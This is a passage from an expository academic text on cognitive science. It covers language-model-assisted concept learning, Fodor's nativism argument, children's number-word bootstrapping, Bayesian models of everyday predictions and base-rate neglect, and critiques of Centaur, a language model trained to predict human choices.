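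### Human text inside the model

GPT-4 learned from text in which people describe patterns, set puzzles and write programs, which may be why the hypotheses it proposes resemble people's. If so, the resemblance does not explain why people think of one hypothesis and not another, which is much of what a theory of concept learning ought to explain.

The training data might even have included the answers, because Rule and colleagues' lists were publicly available online. So when the researchers tested Codex, an earlier language model trained on computer code, they also gave it new lists for the same procedures. Codex did about as well on these, which suggests that it hadn't memorised the originals. But the test doesn't measure how much Codex learned from the many programs people have written to reverse a list or remove its third element.

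Piriyakulkij and colleagues have a partial reply. GPT-4 alone did not solve the list tasks or make the same pattern of errors as people. It did both only when combined with particles and Bayes' rule, so training on human text was not enough by itself. This result may not apply to later language models trained to reason at length before answering. Piriyakulkij and colleagues left these out because they consider them less like human associative learning and because such models learn to give one best answer instead of several plausible ones.

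Whether the model's training on human text is a problem also depends on what the theory is meant to explain. The adults in these experiments had also spent decades hearing, reading and using language. A theory of what an adult does in the 15 seconds before answering can reasonably assume her existing ideas, and a language model may be a fair substitute for them, but a theory of how she acquired those ideas can't assume them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that their model doesn't explain how people develop adult abilities without enormous amounts of text, and that it cannot learn anything GPT-4 doesn't already understand.

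Models without a language model also start with human knowledge, since Rule and colleagues chose the eight operations for revising programs and Zhou and colleagues chose the musical ones. But anyone can read those lists, and Rule and colleagues could trace most of their model's failures to missing operations, whereas nobody can list what GPT-4 contributes. One way to measure its contribution would be to replace it with a network trained on only as much language as a child hears, leaving the particles and the priors unchanged. If the model then needed thousands of proposals to learn what people learn, GPT-4's training would be most of the explanation. Even if five proposals were still enough, researchers would still disagree about whether such a search can create new concepts or only combine old ones.

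## Children's new concepts and the argument that learning cannot create them

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a search through hypotheses cannot create a new concept. If he was right, models of concept learning describe only how people choose among concepts they could already think with. Children are the obvious test case, because they seem to keep acquiring concepts they once lacked.

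### Fodor's argument

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out the argument in a form she takes from the philosopher Georges Rey. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming one of them.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts she already has, so the only new concepts she can learn are logical combinations of old ones.
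3. Most concepts that a single word expresses, such as "dog", are not logical combinations of other concepts.
4. To learn "dog", she would therefore have to confirm a hypothesis that already contained the concept "dog".
5. So nobody learns the concept "dog", and since people have it, it must be innate.

A child with the concepts "small" and "red" can form "small or red" and check it against examples. A formula for "dog" is harder to find. For example, "a four-legged animal that barks" includes foxes and excludes a dog that has lost a leg.

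Few people can accept that the concept "carburettor" is innate. Carey calls the view that nearly all such concepts are innate "Mad Dog Nativism". But even if the concept "dog" is built from simpler ones, a weaker conclusion follows. If every new concept is a combination of old ones, learning never lets people express anything they couldn't already express.

Bayesian models closely fit Fodor's description of learning. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) explain in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* that the learning problem defines the hypothesis space, so the learner has that space from the start. A hypothesis outside it has a prior probability of zero, which under Bayes' rule stays at zero whatever the data. For example, a model of the number game that lacked the hypothesis "prime numbers" might settle on "odd numbers" when given 3, 7, 13 and 29, and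 giving it more primes would not lead it to "prime numbers".

### What a learner could represent and what she has considered

In *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), Perfors replies by distinguishing two hypothesis spaces. The latent space contains everything the learner's system of representation could express. The explicit space contains the hypotheses she has actually formed and can compare, test and use. Perfors compares the latent space to everything that someone could type on an English typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian or a painting by Vermeer. The explicit space corresponds to the pages typed so far.

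On this view, learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". All concepts are innate in the sense that the brain could represent them, but having a concept ordinarily means being able to think with it, and people can learn to do that.

She also argues that no learner could add to its latent space. If a process that added a hypothesis followed rules, those rules would define a larger space that already contained the hypothesis. If the process followed no rules, the hypothesis would appear at random and nobody could explain it. The argument applies equally to brains and neural networks, so a fixed hypothesis space is not a defect specific to Bayesian models.

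Perfors also answers the "dog" problem, arguing that "dog" could have parts without having a definition. The parts from which a brain builds its hypotheses need not be concepts that anyone can think about or put into words, just as typewriter keys are not documents.

In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) take this idea further. They suggest that if the mind is a kind of computer, a universal programming language can express even "bureaucrat", and a child could in principle learn the concept by searching for the right program. This would answer Fodor's claim that "bureaucrat" is innate, because the child would need only a few simple operations at birth. His weaker conclusion, that learning cannot make the language more expressive, would still hold completely, because the language can already express every program.

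The concession matters little, because children's ability to express a concept explains little about how they acquire it. A typewriter can produce *The Tempest*, but listing its keys doesn't explain how Shakespeare wrote the play. A theory of how children acquire concepts has to specify which operations they start with and how they get from these to a new concept in the time they have. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for counting.

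### How children learn number words

Children learn to recite number words before they know what the words mean. A two-year-old may say "one, two, three, four, five, six" much as she would recite a rhyme. In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn tested what such children understood by asking them for particular numbers of objects. Some gave one object when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Later, children could also give two objects correctly, then three and sometimes four.

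Learning these first three or four words takes roughly a year. Then, at about three and a half, children begin to give the right number of objects for every word on their list. Psychologists say these children have grasped the cardinal principle, which is that the last word reached when counting a set gives the number of objects in it.

Before that, children know something about the higher number words. When Wynn asked for "four balloons", children who did not know exactly what "four" meant still chose a picture of several balloons over a picture of a few. They did not do this when asked for "blicket balloons". But in 2008 Barbara Sarnecka and Carey found that children at this stage don't know that adding an object to a set means moving forward on the list.

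We would expect a learner who only tracked which words went with which sets to learn "five", "six" and "seven" gradually, one after another. The change at three and a half is therefore good evidence that children discover something general about the list of number words.

### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey (2004) proposes that children make this discovery by a process she calls bootstrapping. Infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects and can roughly estimate larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. The memorised list provides placeholders, words that have an order but little meaning yet. The child first attaches "one", "two" and "three" to small sets she can hold in mind. She then draws what Carey calls a "wild analogy" between moving to the next word and adding one object, and extends it to the rest of the list, so that "seven" comes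 to mean one more than six.

Independent evidence suggests that words can guide children to a relation in this way. Mary Jo Rattermann and Dedre Gentner taught young children to call three objects of decreasing size "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby". The labels helped the children match objects by relative size, even when a different object looked more like the one they were trying to match.

Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, holds that children use bootstrapping to build systems more powerful than the ones they started with. She rejects Fodor's claim that all learning is hypothesis testing. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating a new food will avoid that food afterwards, without having compared any explanations. This refutes the general claim, but a food aversion is very different from a concept of seven. In the last step of bootstrapping, the child generalises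 from three cases, which looks much more like adopting a hypothesis.

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that this last step assumes what it should explain. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the words up to "nine" and have made Carey's generalisation. Fran then learns the usual words, while Jan learns a list that returns to "none" after "nine". For 11 cookies, Fran says "eleven" and Jan says "one". Both follow the rule that the next word means one more object, but Jan has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle. A child can therefore get the natural numbers from the rule only if her list already has their structure.

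When the twins adopt the rule, neither has met a list that continues past "nine", so they have no alternatives to choose between. This differs from the usual problem, in which the evidence fits many hypotheses. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replied that Rips and his colleagues are mistaken about what counts as a precursor of a concept. A child's list can be a precursor without being the whole number system, but we still need to explain how she learns that the list never loops.

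### A program that learns to count

Other critics found bootstrapping too vague to assess. *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization* (De Benedetto and Poth, 2024) responds by describing it as a process that repeatedly blends different kinds of representation, as happens when scientists develop new theories. Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a working model of bootstrapping that starts with 15 operations, including testing whether a set has one, two or three objects, removing an object from a set, and moving to the next word on the count list. Each hypothesis is a program that takes a set and returns a number word. A child who knows only "one" and "two" might have the program "if there is one object, say 'one'; if there are two, say 'two'; otherwise give no answer".

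The program for a child who can count is "if there is one object, say 'one'; otherwise remove an object, find the word for what remains, and say the next word". Given three ducks, it removes one duck and then another. The last duck gives "one", so two ducks give "two" and three ducks give "three". The program is recursive because it uses itself to find the word for the remaining objects.

The prior favours short programs, as in Rational Rules, and adds a penalty for recursion. The likelihood allows for misunderstandings. In one setting, with ten number words, the word a child hears has a probability of 0.775 if her program gives that word, 0.025 if it gives another, and 0.1 if it gives no answer. Each correct use of "four" or a higher word favours the counting program over a program that gives only the first three by 0.775 to 0.1, or nearly 8 to 1. The penalty makes a recursive program about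 72 billion times less probable at the start. If we ignore misheard words and the lengths of the programs, overcoming this penalty would take 13 correct uses.

Piantadosi and colleagues generated data using the frequencies of number words in recorded speech to children. As the data accumulated, the model learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then jumped to the counting program. It learned the first three words early because they are common and need only simple programs. The jump was sudden because at some point replacing the whole program became better than adding another word.

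The penalty for recursion largely determines when the jump to counting occurs. Without the penalty, the model starts counting soon after learning "one", and a much larger penalty leaves it with only four number words for a long time. The stages appear in the right order over a wide range of penalties, so their order is a success for the model, but the model doesn't predict their timing.

The model can also learn a circular counting system, so its operations don't force it to learn ordinary counting. When six objects went with "one" and seven with "two", it learned to start again after "five", although the researchers had to steer its search towards certain recursive programs. With ordinary data, the circular program is longer and fits worse than the one for ordinary counting.

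Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, nevertheless deny that this is bootstrapping in Carey's sense. The model only recombines its 15 operations and confirms the result, which fits Fodor's claim that learning adds no expressive power. They also object that the model learns a different procedure from the one children use, and that what it learns is consistent with a number sequence that stops at ten or loops back to one.

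They are right about expressive power, and Piantadosi and his colleagues say much the same, attributing new concepts to new combinations and accepting that the underlying language may never change. Piantadosi and his colleagues also concede that they don't explain how children learn that the next number word is always a new one. One child who had not learned this told an interviewer that the numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then started again at zero.

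### What the stages can and cannot establish

The model and Carey's theory explain the same stages differently. In the model, children start counting when they have heard too many higher number words to explain with a program that covers only three. In Carey's theory, they start when they notice an analogy among the number words they already understand. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a record of which words children know at each age.

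Experiments that change what children hear are more informative. More practice with "one", "two" and "three" could help a child who already knows these words to notice the analogy, but it should not help her if the model is right. In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues cite a 2020 intervention study in which extra counting of small sets sped up the transition. This favours the explanation based on analogy, although the practice may also have made children more fluent with the list or more interested in counting.

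Das and colleagues have built a model around the analogy. It searches for a new language for representing numbers, with a bias towards languages in which the same relation links neighbouring words and neighbouring quantities. They say that earlier models left Fodor's objection unanswered because the designers of those models supplied the necessary operations. But their search covers 75 languages chosen in advance, including languages that match the stages seen in children, so Rips and his colleagues could make the same complaint about it.

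Observational studies have other limits. Children who hear more talk about numbers know more number words, even when researchers allow for their families' social and economic position. A statistical learner would show the same pattern, but parents may also talk more about numbers to children who already understand them. And if a child fails a test in March and passes it in June, researchers can't tell from those results whether she changed in a day or over ten weeks.

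The stages also don't settle the dispute over what children start with. Barner argues that small and large numbers are separate learning problems, and that children don't build either from perception. In his view, they learn small numbers with the same logic that supports other number marking in language, such as plurals. A Bayesian model can also describe a child's answers well without describing how she learned. Sarnecka and Negen (2012) list modelling performance on a task and modelling learning as separate uses of Bayesian methods.

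Carey thinks that expressive power is worth discussing only for concepts available for use, because no behavioural study could detect a concept that a child merely has the potential to acquire. She points out that if "possessing" a concept means being able to acquire it, even the firmest opponent of innate ideas would agree that everyone possesses "quark" at birth.

### The same evidence in two orders

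Controlling everything a child hears about numbers for a year would be nearly impossible, but an experiment on adults can control the order of their evidence in ten minutes. For *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley showed people a "magic egg" with stripes and spots that changed the length of a stick when it touched it. The hidden rule was

new length = stripes × old length − spots

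so an egg with two stripes and one spot turned a stick of three segments into one of five. (For half the participants, stripes and spots had each other's roles.)

One group of 107 people first saw three examples that showed only the multiplication, and then three that involved both features. Another group of 117 saw the two sets in the reverse order. All six examples stayed on the screen. At the end, 38 percent of those who began with multiplication described the whole rule, compared with 6 percent of those who began with the harder examples. In the latter group, 89 percent started with complicated guesses, and half of those people kept or elaborated their guesses after seeing the simpler examples.

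The researchers' model, which adds "stripes × old length" to its library after finding it, reproduced the effect of order. A version of Rational Rules that could not store parts did not reproduce the effect, because it tended to find the rule in either order.

The model's prediction was less accurate in a further condition, where people learned about subtraction first. It predicted that they would build "stripes × (old length − spots)", which fitted all their examples, but only five of 126 people gave that rule, and more gave the original one. The researchers suggest that people prefer to combine parts by adding or subtracting, and that some went back over the earlier examples.

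These adults already knew how to multiply and subtract, so the experiment could not show an increase in expressive power. The two main groups could express the same rules and had seen the same six examples, yet one was about six times as likely to find the answer. A model that predicts which concepts a person will form therefore needs to include what she has already worked out, as well as what she could express and what she has seen.

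## Judgements of probability, and what a good fit proves

The rule about eggs and sticks was new to every participant, so the researchers knew exactly what evidence each person had. In daily life, adults answer questions from years of unrecorded experience. But for some of these questions, public records contain the facts that a well-informed person would have picked up, so researchers can work out how an ideal Bayesian would answer and compare that with people's answers.

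### Guessing a total from one number

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates to guess a total from a single figure. For example, students predicted how much a film would earn in total if it had earned 10 million dollars so far, how long a man of 39 would live, or how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities, and different students received different figures.

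In the model, t is the figure given in the question and T is the unknown total. The likelihood assumes that someone is equally likely to come across the film, man or poem at any point, so every t up to T has probability 1/T. A smaller total therefore makes the observed figure more probable, which is the size principle from the number game. The prior is the distribution of real totals, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum drew from data such as the takings of 5,302 films. The model's guess is the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

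The best rule for guessing depends on the shape of the prior. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. Their takings roughly follow a power law, in which P(T) is proportional to 1/T^γ for some constant γ. Multiplying this by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/T^(γ+1). The probability that the total exceeds some value x larger than t is then

P(T > x | t) = (t/x)^γ

Setting this probability to one half gives a median of 2^(1/γ) × t, so the best guess is a fixed multiple of the takings so far, about 1.5 for real films. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that the same rule would be absurd for life spans, because it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112.

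| Quantity | Distribution of real totals | Best guess | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans | Bell curve around 75 years | About 75 for the young, slightly more than t for the old | 18 years: about 75 |
| Film takings | Power law | 1.5 × t | $40 million: $60 million |
| Pharaohs' reigns | One hump and a long tail (an Erlang distribution) | t + 6.5 years | 11 years: 17.5 |

The students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the model's for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had not adjusted any of the model's settings to fit the answers. The guesses also changed with t in a different way for each kind of quantity, so the students can't have applied one rule, such as doubling t, to everything.

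The results for some of the experiment's nine quantities need more explanation. The students' guesses about cake baking times were close to the model's, even though real baking times are distributed irregularly. When asked about marriages, 52 percent of the students answered that they last "forever", so Griffiths and Tenenbaum left this question out. Nobody knows the true distribution of time spent on hold to a telephone box office, so the researchers chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers. The good fit is therefore uninformative.

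Students' predictions of how long pharaohs would reign were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, well above the truth. A prior based on that answer predicts 12.4 more years beyond the reign so far, instead of 6.5, which closely matches the original predictions. The students apparently reasoned sensibly from a mistaken belief about the length of reigns. This fit is better evidence than the one for waiting times, because the new prior came from different people answering a different question.

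### Two remembered cases

Each student had made only one guess about each quantity, so the close match was to the group's guesses as a whole. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that a group of poorly informed individuals could produce such a match too. In their model, MinK, each person remembers only a few cases, usually two, discards any smaller than the figure in the question, and answers with the smallest one left. For example, someone who remembers men dying at 40 and 80 would predict that a 50-year-old will die at 80. If no case is large enough, the person adds a fixed percentage to the figure.

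Each person in the MinK model knows almost nothing about the distribution, but different people remember different cases, so their pooled answers reproduce it. Answering with the smallest suitable case also favours smaller totals, much as the Bayesian likelihood does. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) acknowledge in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that MinK fitted the group data more precisely than the Bayesian model did.

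Lewandowsky and his colleagues distinguished the two models by using each answer to set the next question. If someone predicts that a poem has 30 lines, the next question about poems concerns a line chosen at random from those 30. Suppose a person follows MinK and remembers poems of 14 and 30 lines. Once a question concerns one of the first 14 lines, she answers 14, so every later question also concerns one of those lines and her answer stays the same.

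A Bayesian who draws each answer at random from her posterior behaves differently. Suppose she believes that 80 percent of poems have 10 lines and the rest have 20. If she answers 10, the next question is about one of the first ten lines, and her posterior probability of 20 lines is 1/9, so she switches to 20 one time in nine. If she answers 20, half the next questions are about a line beyond the tenth, and she must say 20 again. In the other half she says 10 with probability 8/9, so overall she switches to 10 four times in nine. In the long run, 80 percent of her answers are 10, which matches her prior. Griffiths and Kalish had proved that this happens with any prior, under mild conditions.

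The experiment's 35 participants made 20 linked predictions about each of eight quantities, with questions about different quantities mixed together. They did not settle on a single answer for each quantity. In the last ten questions about film takings, predictions rose by an average of 86 cents for each extra dollar in the question, and only one person's predictions did not rise. For film lengths, 16 people's predictions did not rise, but the Bayesian model also predicts an almost flat line for these questions because most films have similar lengths.

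People's answers were also distributed similarly to the real values. Across the six quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues could analyse, the Bayesian model's average error was 11.1, compared with 30.1 for MinK with two remembered cases, although MinK was slightly more accurate for poems and life spans. These results are strong evidence against the idea that each person relies on the same two or three cases every time.

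The experiment is not evidence against the idea that people rely on a few cases at a time. Lewandowsky and colleagues explain that a person might have many cases in memory, retrieve a few new ones for each question, and choose among those large enough to be possible answers, favouring smaller totals. Her answers in this experiment would be indistinguishable from the Bayesian model's. They also accept that nobody can observe a person's prior separately from how she turns beliefs into answers. The 2006 model used the median of the posterior as its answer, whereas this one used a random draw from the posterior. Both fit the group data because the median of many random draws is close to the median of the posterior, but they describe individuals who answer in different ways.

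### The taxicab problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments make people's reasoning look much worse. In their best-known problem about base rates, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off in a city where 85 percent of taxis are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness says that the taxi was Blue, and tests show that at night she identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. Participants were asked how probable it was that the taxi was Blue.

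Consider 100 such accidents. Blue taxis cause 15 of them, and the witness correctly says "Blue" in 12. Green taxis cause the other 85, and she wrongly says "Blue" in 17. She therefore says "Blue" 29 times and is right in 12 of these cases, so the answer is 12/29, or 41 percent. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(Blue | witness says "Blue") = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.41

Tversky and Kahneman found that both the most common answer and the median were 80 percent, which is the witness's reliability. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because the answer ignores how common each kind of taxi is.

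People do not always ignore base rates. In another version, the two companies had the same number of taxis, but Green taxis caused 85 percent of accidents. The mathematics is the same, but the median answer fell to about 60 percent. Tversky and Kahneman's causal explanation was that a high accident rate suggests Green drivers are careless, which seems relevant to who caused this accident, whereas the size of a fleet does not seem relevant.

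Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that their results contradict the claim that people judge by rules of thumb that are insensitive to priors. But the taxicab results show that people can be almost completely insensitive to a prior in another task. Averaging doesn't explain the difference, because both findings concern medians. A more plausible explanation is that people had encountered films and deaths many times but had read only one sentence about the taxis. If so, people may be good at using frequencies they have learned from experience and bad at combining percentages on a page. But the tasks also differ in other ways, including the kind of answer they require, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

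### Probabilities from a few mental samples

Some apparent errors could be a by-product of approximate Bayesian reasoning. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge how probable an event is by remembering or imagining a few cases. For example, someone at a fair might judge her chance of knocking a coconut off its stand by imagining several throws and counting the successes.

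Using the proportion of successes as the answer would be unwise with so few cases. Someone who imagined one successful throw would conclude that she couldn't miss. In the model, people therefore adjust the proportion with a general-purpose prior about probabilities:

estimate = (successes + β) / (cases + 2β)

The setting β has the same effect as if the person had already seen β successes and β failures. If β is 1, all probabilities start out equally likely, and one success in one case gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1.

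The adjustment moves estimates towards one half. With ten cases and β = 1, an event whose true probability is 0.05 gets an average estimate of (0.5 + 1)/12 = 0.125, and one whose true probability is 0.95 gets 0.875. This matches conservatism, people's tendency to avoid extreme values, which is one of the most reliable findings about probability judgements. The effect shrinks as people consider more cases. With 100, the estimate for the rarer event would average 0.059.

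The adjustment also makes a person's estimates inconsistent with one another. Suppose she imagines a single throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off. With β = 1, her estimate is 2/3 for hitting the coconut, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and his colleagues accept this inconsistency because the adjustment makes individual estimates more accurate. Someone who imagines new throws for each question would usually give inconsistent answers even without the adjustment.

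In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The model can produce this error if people consider fewer cases for the combination, which may be harder to imagine. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.05, and the event together with a further detail has a probability of 0.04. With ten cases for the event and five for the combination, the average estimates are (0.5 + 1)/12 = 0.125 and (0.2 + 1)/7 = 0.171. The person rates the combination as more likely, even though the cases she imagines occur with the right frequencies.

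Judgements of probability also depend on which cases come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter. Zhu and colleagues explain that "ing" is a better cue for retrieving words. The error here comes from how people retrieve examples, not from the formula for adjusting proportions.

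The formula doesn't explain the usual answer to the taxicab problem either. If people imagined cases from the correct posterior, their average estimate would lie between 0.41 and 0.5 however few cases they considered, though individual estimates could be far from the average. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" and the probabilities people attach to those phrases. With that value and one imagined case per person, 41 percent of people would answer 0.82 and the other 59 percent would answer 0.18, so the median would be 0.18 rather than the usual 0.80.

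To explain the 80 percent, the theory needs a further assumption about which cases people imagine. For instance, they might imagine the witness identifying taxis and count how often she is right, without first making most of the taxis Green. That would produce 80 percent, but the explanation would come entirely from the assumption, which just restates base-rate neglect in terms of samples. Zhu and colleagues' account, which relies on few samples and a general-purpose prior, is much more convincing for conservatism.

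Even there, a different theory makes the same predictions. In the model called probability theory plus noise, developed by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, people use the raw proportion but sometimes misread a success as a failure or the reverse. If they misread each case with probability d, the average estimate for an event of probability p is

(1 − 2d) × p + d

This equals the average estimate in the Bayesian sampler if d = β/(cases + 2β). With ten cases and β = 1, d is 1/12, and an event of probability 0.05 again gets 0.125. Estimates move towards one half because of a sensible correction in the Bayesian sampler and because of mistakes in the other model, so measuring conservatism more precisely would not distinguish the two models.

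The models do differ in their predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the probability of rain given that it is cold, and about how much a person's estimates vary. In two new experiments, the Bayesian sampler predicted average judgements better, but which model better fitted the spread of individuals' answers depended on how many cases Zhu and colleagues assumed. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor model that also covers confidence and response times, which gives researchers more ways to test the number of samples.

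### How to make an error look optimal

A critic might suspect that a Bayesian could explain any answer to the taxicab problem. An answer of 80 percent is correct for someone who believes, before hearing the witness, that Blue and Green taxis are equally likely to have caused the accident. It is also correct for someone who accepts the 15 percent base rate but believes the witness is right 96 percent of the time instead of 80. A modeller who may choose the prior or the likelihood after seeing the answers can therefore describe a standard example of irrationality as perfect Bayesian reasoning.

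Some reinterpretations of this kind are reasonable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how in 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater used Bayesian updating and efficient information-seeking to explain a classic logical fallacy. In the task they studied, people must decide which cases to check to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Logically, they should look for a P without a Q, but many check cases of Q instead.

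Suppose the rule is "if a child eats berries from this hedge, she will be sick". Checking whether healthy children ate the berries could refute the rule, but most children are healthy and most did not eat the berries, so nearly all the checks would reveal nothing. Asking the few sick children what they ate is far more informative. So the usual choice is sensible if both P and Q are rare. This explains people's choices, rather than merely excusing them, only if people believe that P and Q are rare, which a researcher can find out separately.

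Jones and Love (2011) argue in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that Bayesian inference itself is conceptually trivial, since the substantial assumptions are in the hypotheses and in the procedure for approximating the answer. They say that modellers generally don't base their assumptions about the environment on measurements or use the available data on mental processes. They add that researchers rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task, and that many Bayesian models restate existing theories of mental mechanisms.

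In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further, accusing Bayesians of telling "just-so stories". They argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions until almost any behaviour looks optimal, which makes the theory unfalsifiable. They also argued that Bayesian models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives do. MinK's success with the first set of everyday predictions is an example of this second problem, but its failure a year later shows that researchers can sometimes tell Bayesian models apart from simpler ones.

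Other critics argued in 2013 that modellers also choose which tasks to study and report. Someone who studies ten tasks and publishes only the five on which people look optimal will give a false impression of the mind, even if each of the five models is flawless. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did report their less successful questions, so this criticism applies less to their experiment than to the general claim that people's everyday judgements are close to optimal. To support that claim, researchers would need a representative sample of everyday judgements rather than nine quantities they chose themselves.

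Noah Goodman and other Bayesian modellers replied in 2015 that their models are precise and explicit hypotheses, and that faults in particular examples don't show that the whole approach is unsound. The reply is right about individual models. For example, the prediction that people add 6.5 years to a pharaoh's reign was definite and false. But modellers could keep the approach by changing the prior, and critics worry that they could do the same after almost any failure.

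### What would count against a Bayesian model

No single experiment could refute the practice of describing people with Bayes' rule, just as none could refute the use of calculus in physics. Researchers can refute a particular model if they fix its prior and likelihood before seeing the answers it is supposed to predict. They can then change the problem to test its predictions. The table shows the probability that the taxi was Blue according to three models that make different assumptions about people. The second and third were chosen to give 80 percent in the original problem.

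| Share of Blue taxis | Uses the stated figures | Treats both colours as equally likely | Trusts the witness at 96 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 15 percent | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Answers of 0.80 in all three versions would count decisively against the first and third models. They would fit the second, but that model would then describe someone who ignores the base rate whatever it is. Calling her a Bayesian with a fixed prior would add nothing to saying that she repeats the witness's reliability. A Bayesian description becomes informative when the beliefs it attributes to her also explain her answers to other questions. For example, someone who trusted the witness at 96 percent should answer "about 4 percent" when asked how often the witness makes mistakes.

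The model passed a modest test of this kind in the pharaoh experiment, since one group's beliefs about typical reigns explained another group's predictions. A stricter test would measure each person's beliefs and use them to predict that person's answers. The model would fail if those beliefs didn't improve the predictions, or if a simple rule of thumb predicted new answers just as well.

Sean Tauber, Daniel Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers proposed in 2017 that psychologists separate two uses of Bayesian models. Researchers use an optimal model, with a prior and likelihood taken from the environment, to test whether people reason as well as possible. They use a descriptive model to express a theory of what people believe and how they learn in terms of Bayes' rule, and they infer the prior from the data, without claiming that people are rational. Tauber and colleagues argue that much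 of the confusion in the dispute comes from mixing the two.

Under this proposal, a modeller could fit a prior to people's guesses about time spent on hold and conclude that they expect most waits to be short and a few to be very long, but not that their guesses are good. This makes the claims of Bayesian psychology more honest, although it also removes a valuable constraint. If the prior must match real film takings, the modeller can't adjust it to suit people's answers. If she can adjust it, she needs new data and serious rival models to show that her model has captured anything beyond the answers she fitted. For this reason, Tauber and colleagues recommend formal methods for comparing models.

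### Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues took the opposite approach, starting with prediction and leaving the theory for later. They built their model, Centaur, by further training Llama, Meta's large language model, on plain-English descriptions of psychological experiments. The training data contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In one experiment, the text describes trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and reports whether the participant planted each one and how many points she earned. Centaur predicts each choice from the text before it.

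Binz and colleagues kept some participants out of Centaur's training data, then tested whether Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur did better in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Bowers and colleagues.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could predict choices in altered or unfamiliar tasks. One test changed the story around a familiar decision task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Another gave people three options, when the training data contained only two-option versions of such tasks. A third used logical reasoning problems, which had been deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three tests. These results are hard to explain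 as memorised answers, but they don't show which information in the text the predictions depend on.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, investigated this by removing or replacing parts of the text in the four tasks on which Centaur had best matched people. In one condition they removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they kept only the participant's choices, which were a list of letters. In a third they kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

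If Centaur had followed that order, its predictions would have been very poor, because the participants had been doing the original task. But it still predicted their choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. With no instructions and only the list of earlier choices, it did better than the cognitive models on two of the four. Its predictions were best with the original text, so the instructions and the record of trials did affect them.

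Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. Centaur's disregard of the instruction to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the rest of the text, the participant did not always choose J, so a good predictor of her next choice should have disregarded the instruction. A human reader given the same text and prediction task might well have done the same. Similarly, a reader without instructions can infer much of a participant's task from a record of points won and lost.

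The list of bare choices is more damaging because it contains nothing about trees, gardens or points, so any success must come from patterns in the choices themselves. People often repeat or alternate their responses, and a predictor can use this without any information about the task. If someone repeats her last choice 80 percent of the time, a predictor that uses only this fact has an average log-likelihood of −0.50 per choice, compared with −0.69 for tossing a coin. A cognitive model that omits such habits may score worse even if it is right about how people learn which trees to plant. Liu and Ding also cite Xie and Zhu, who removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still scored well above the cognitive models.

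These tests covered only four tasks, and Liu and Ding don't consider the general approach invalid. They recommend testing such models on unusual inputs. But their results show that a large advantage in log-likelihood over a cognitive model doesn't establish that Centaur represents the task as people do.

### A predictor without a theory

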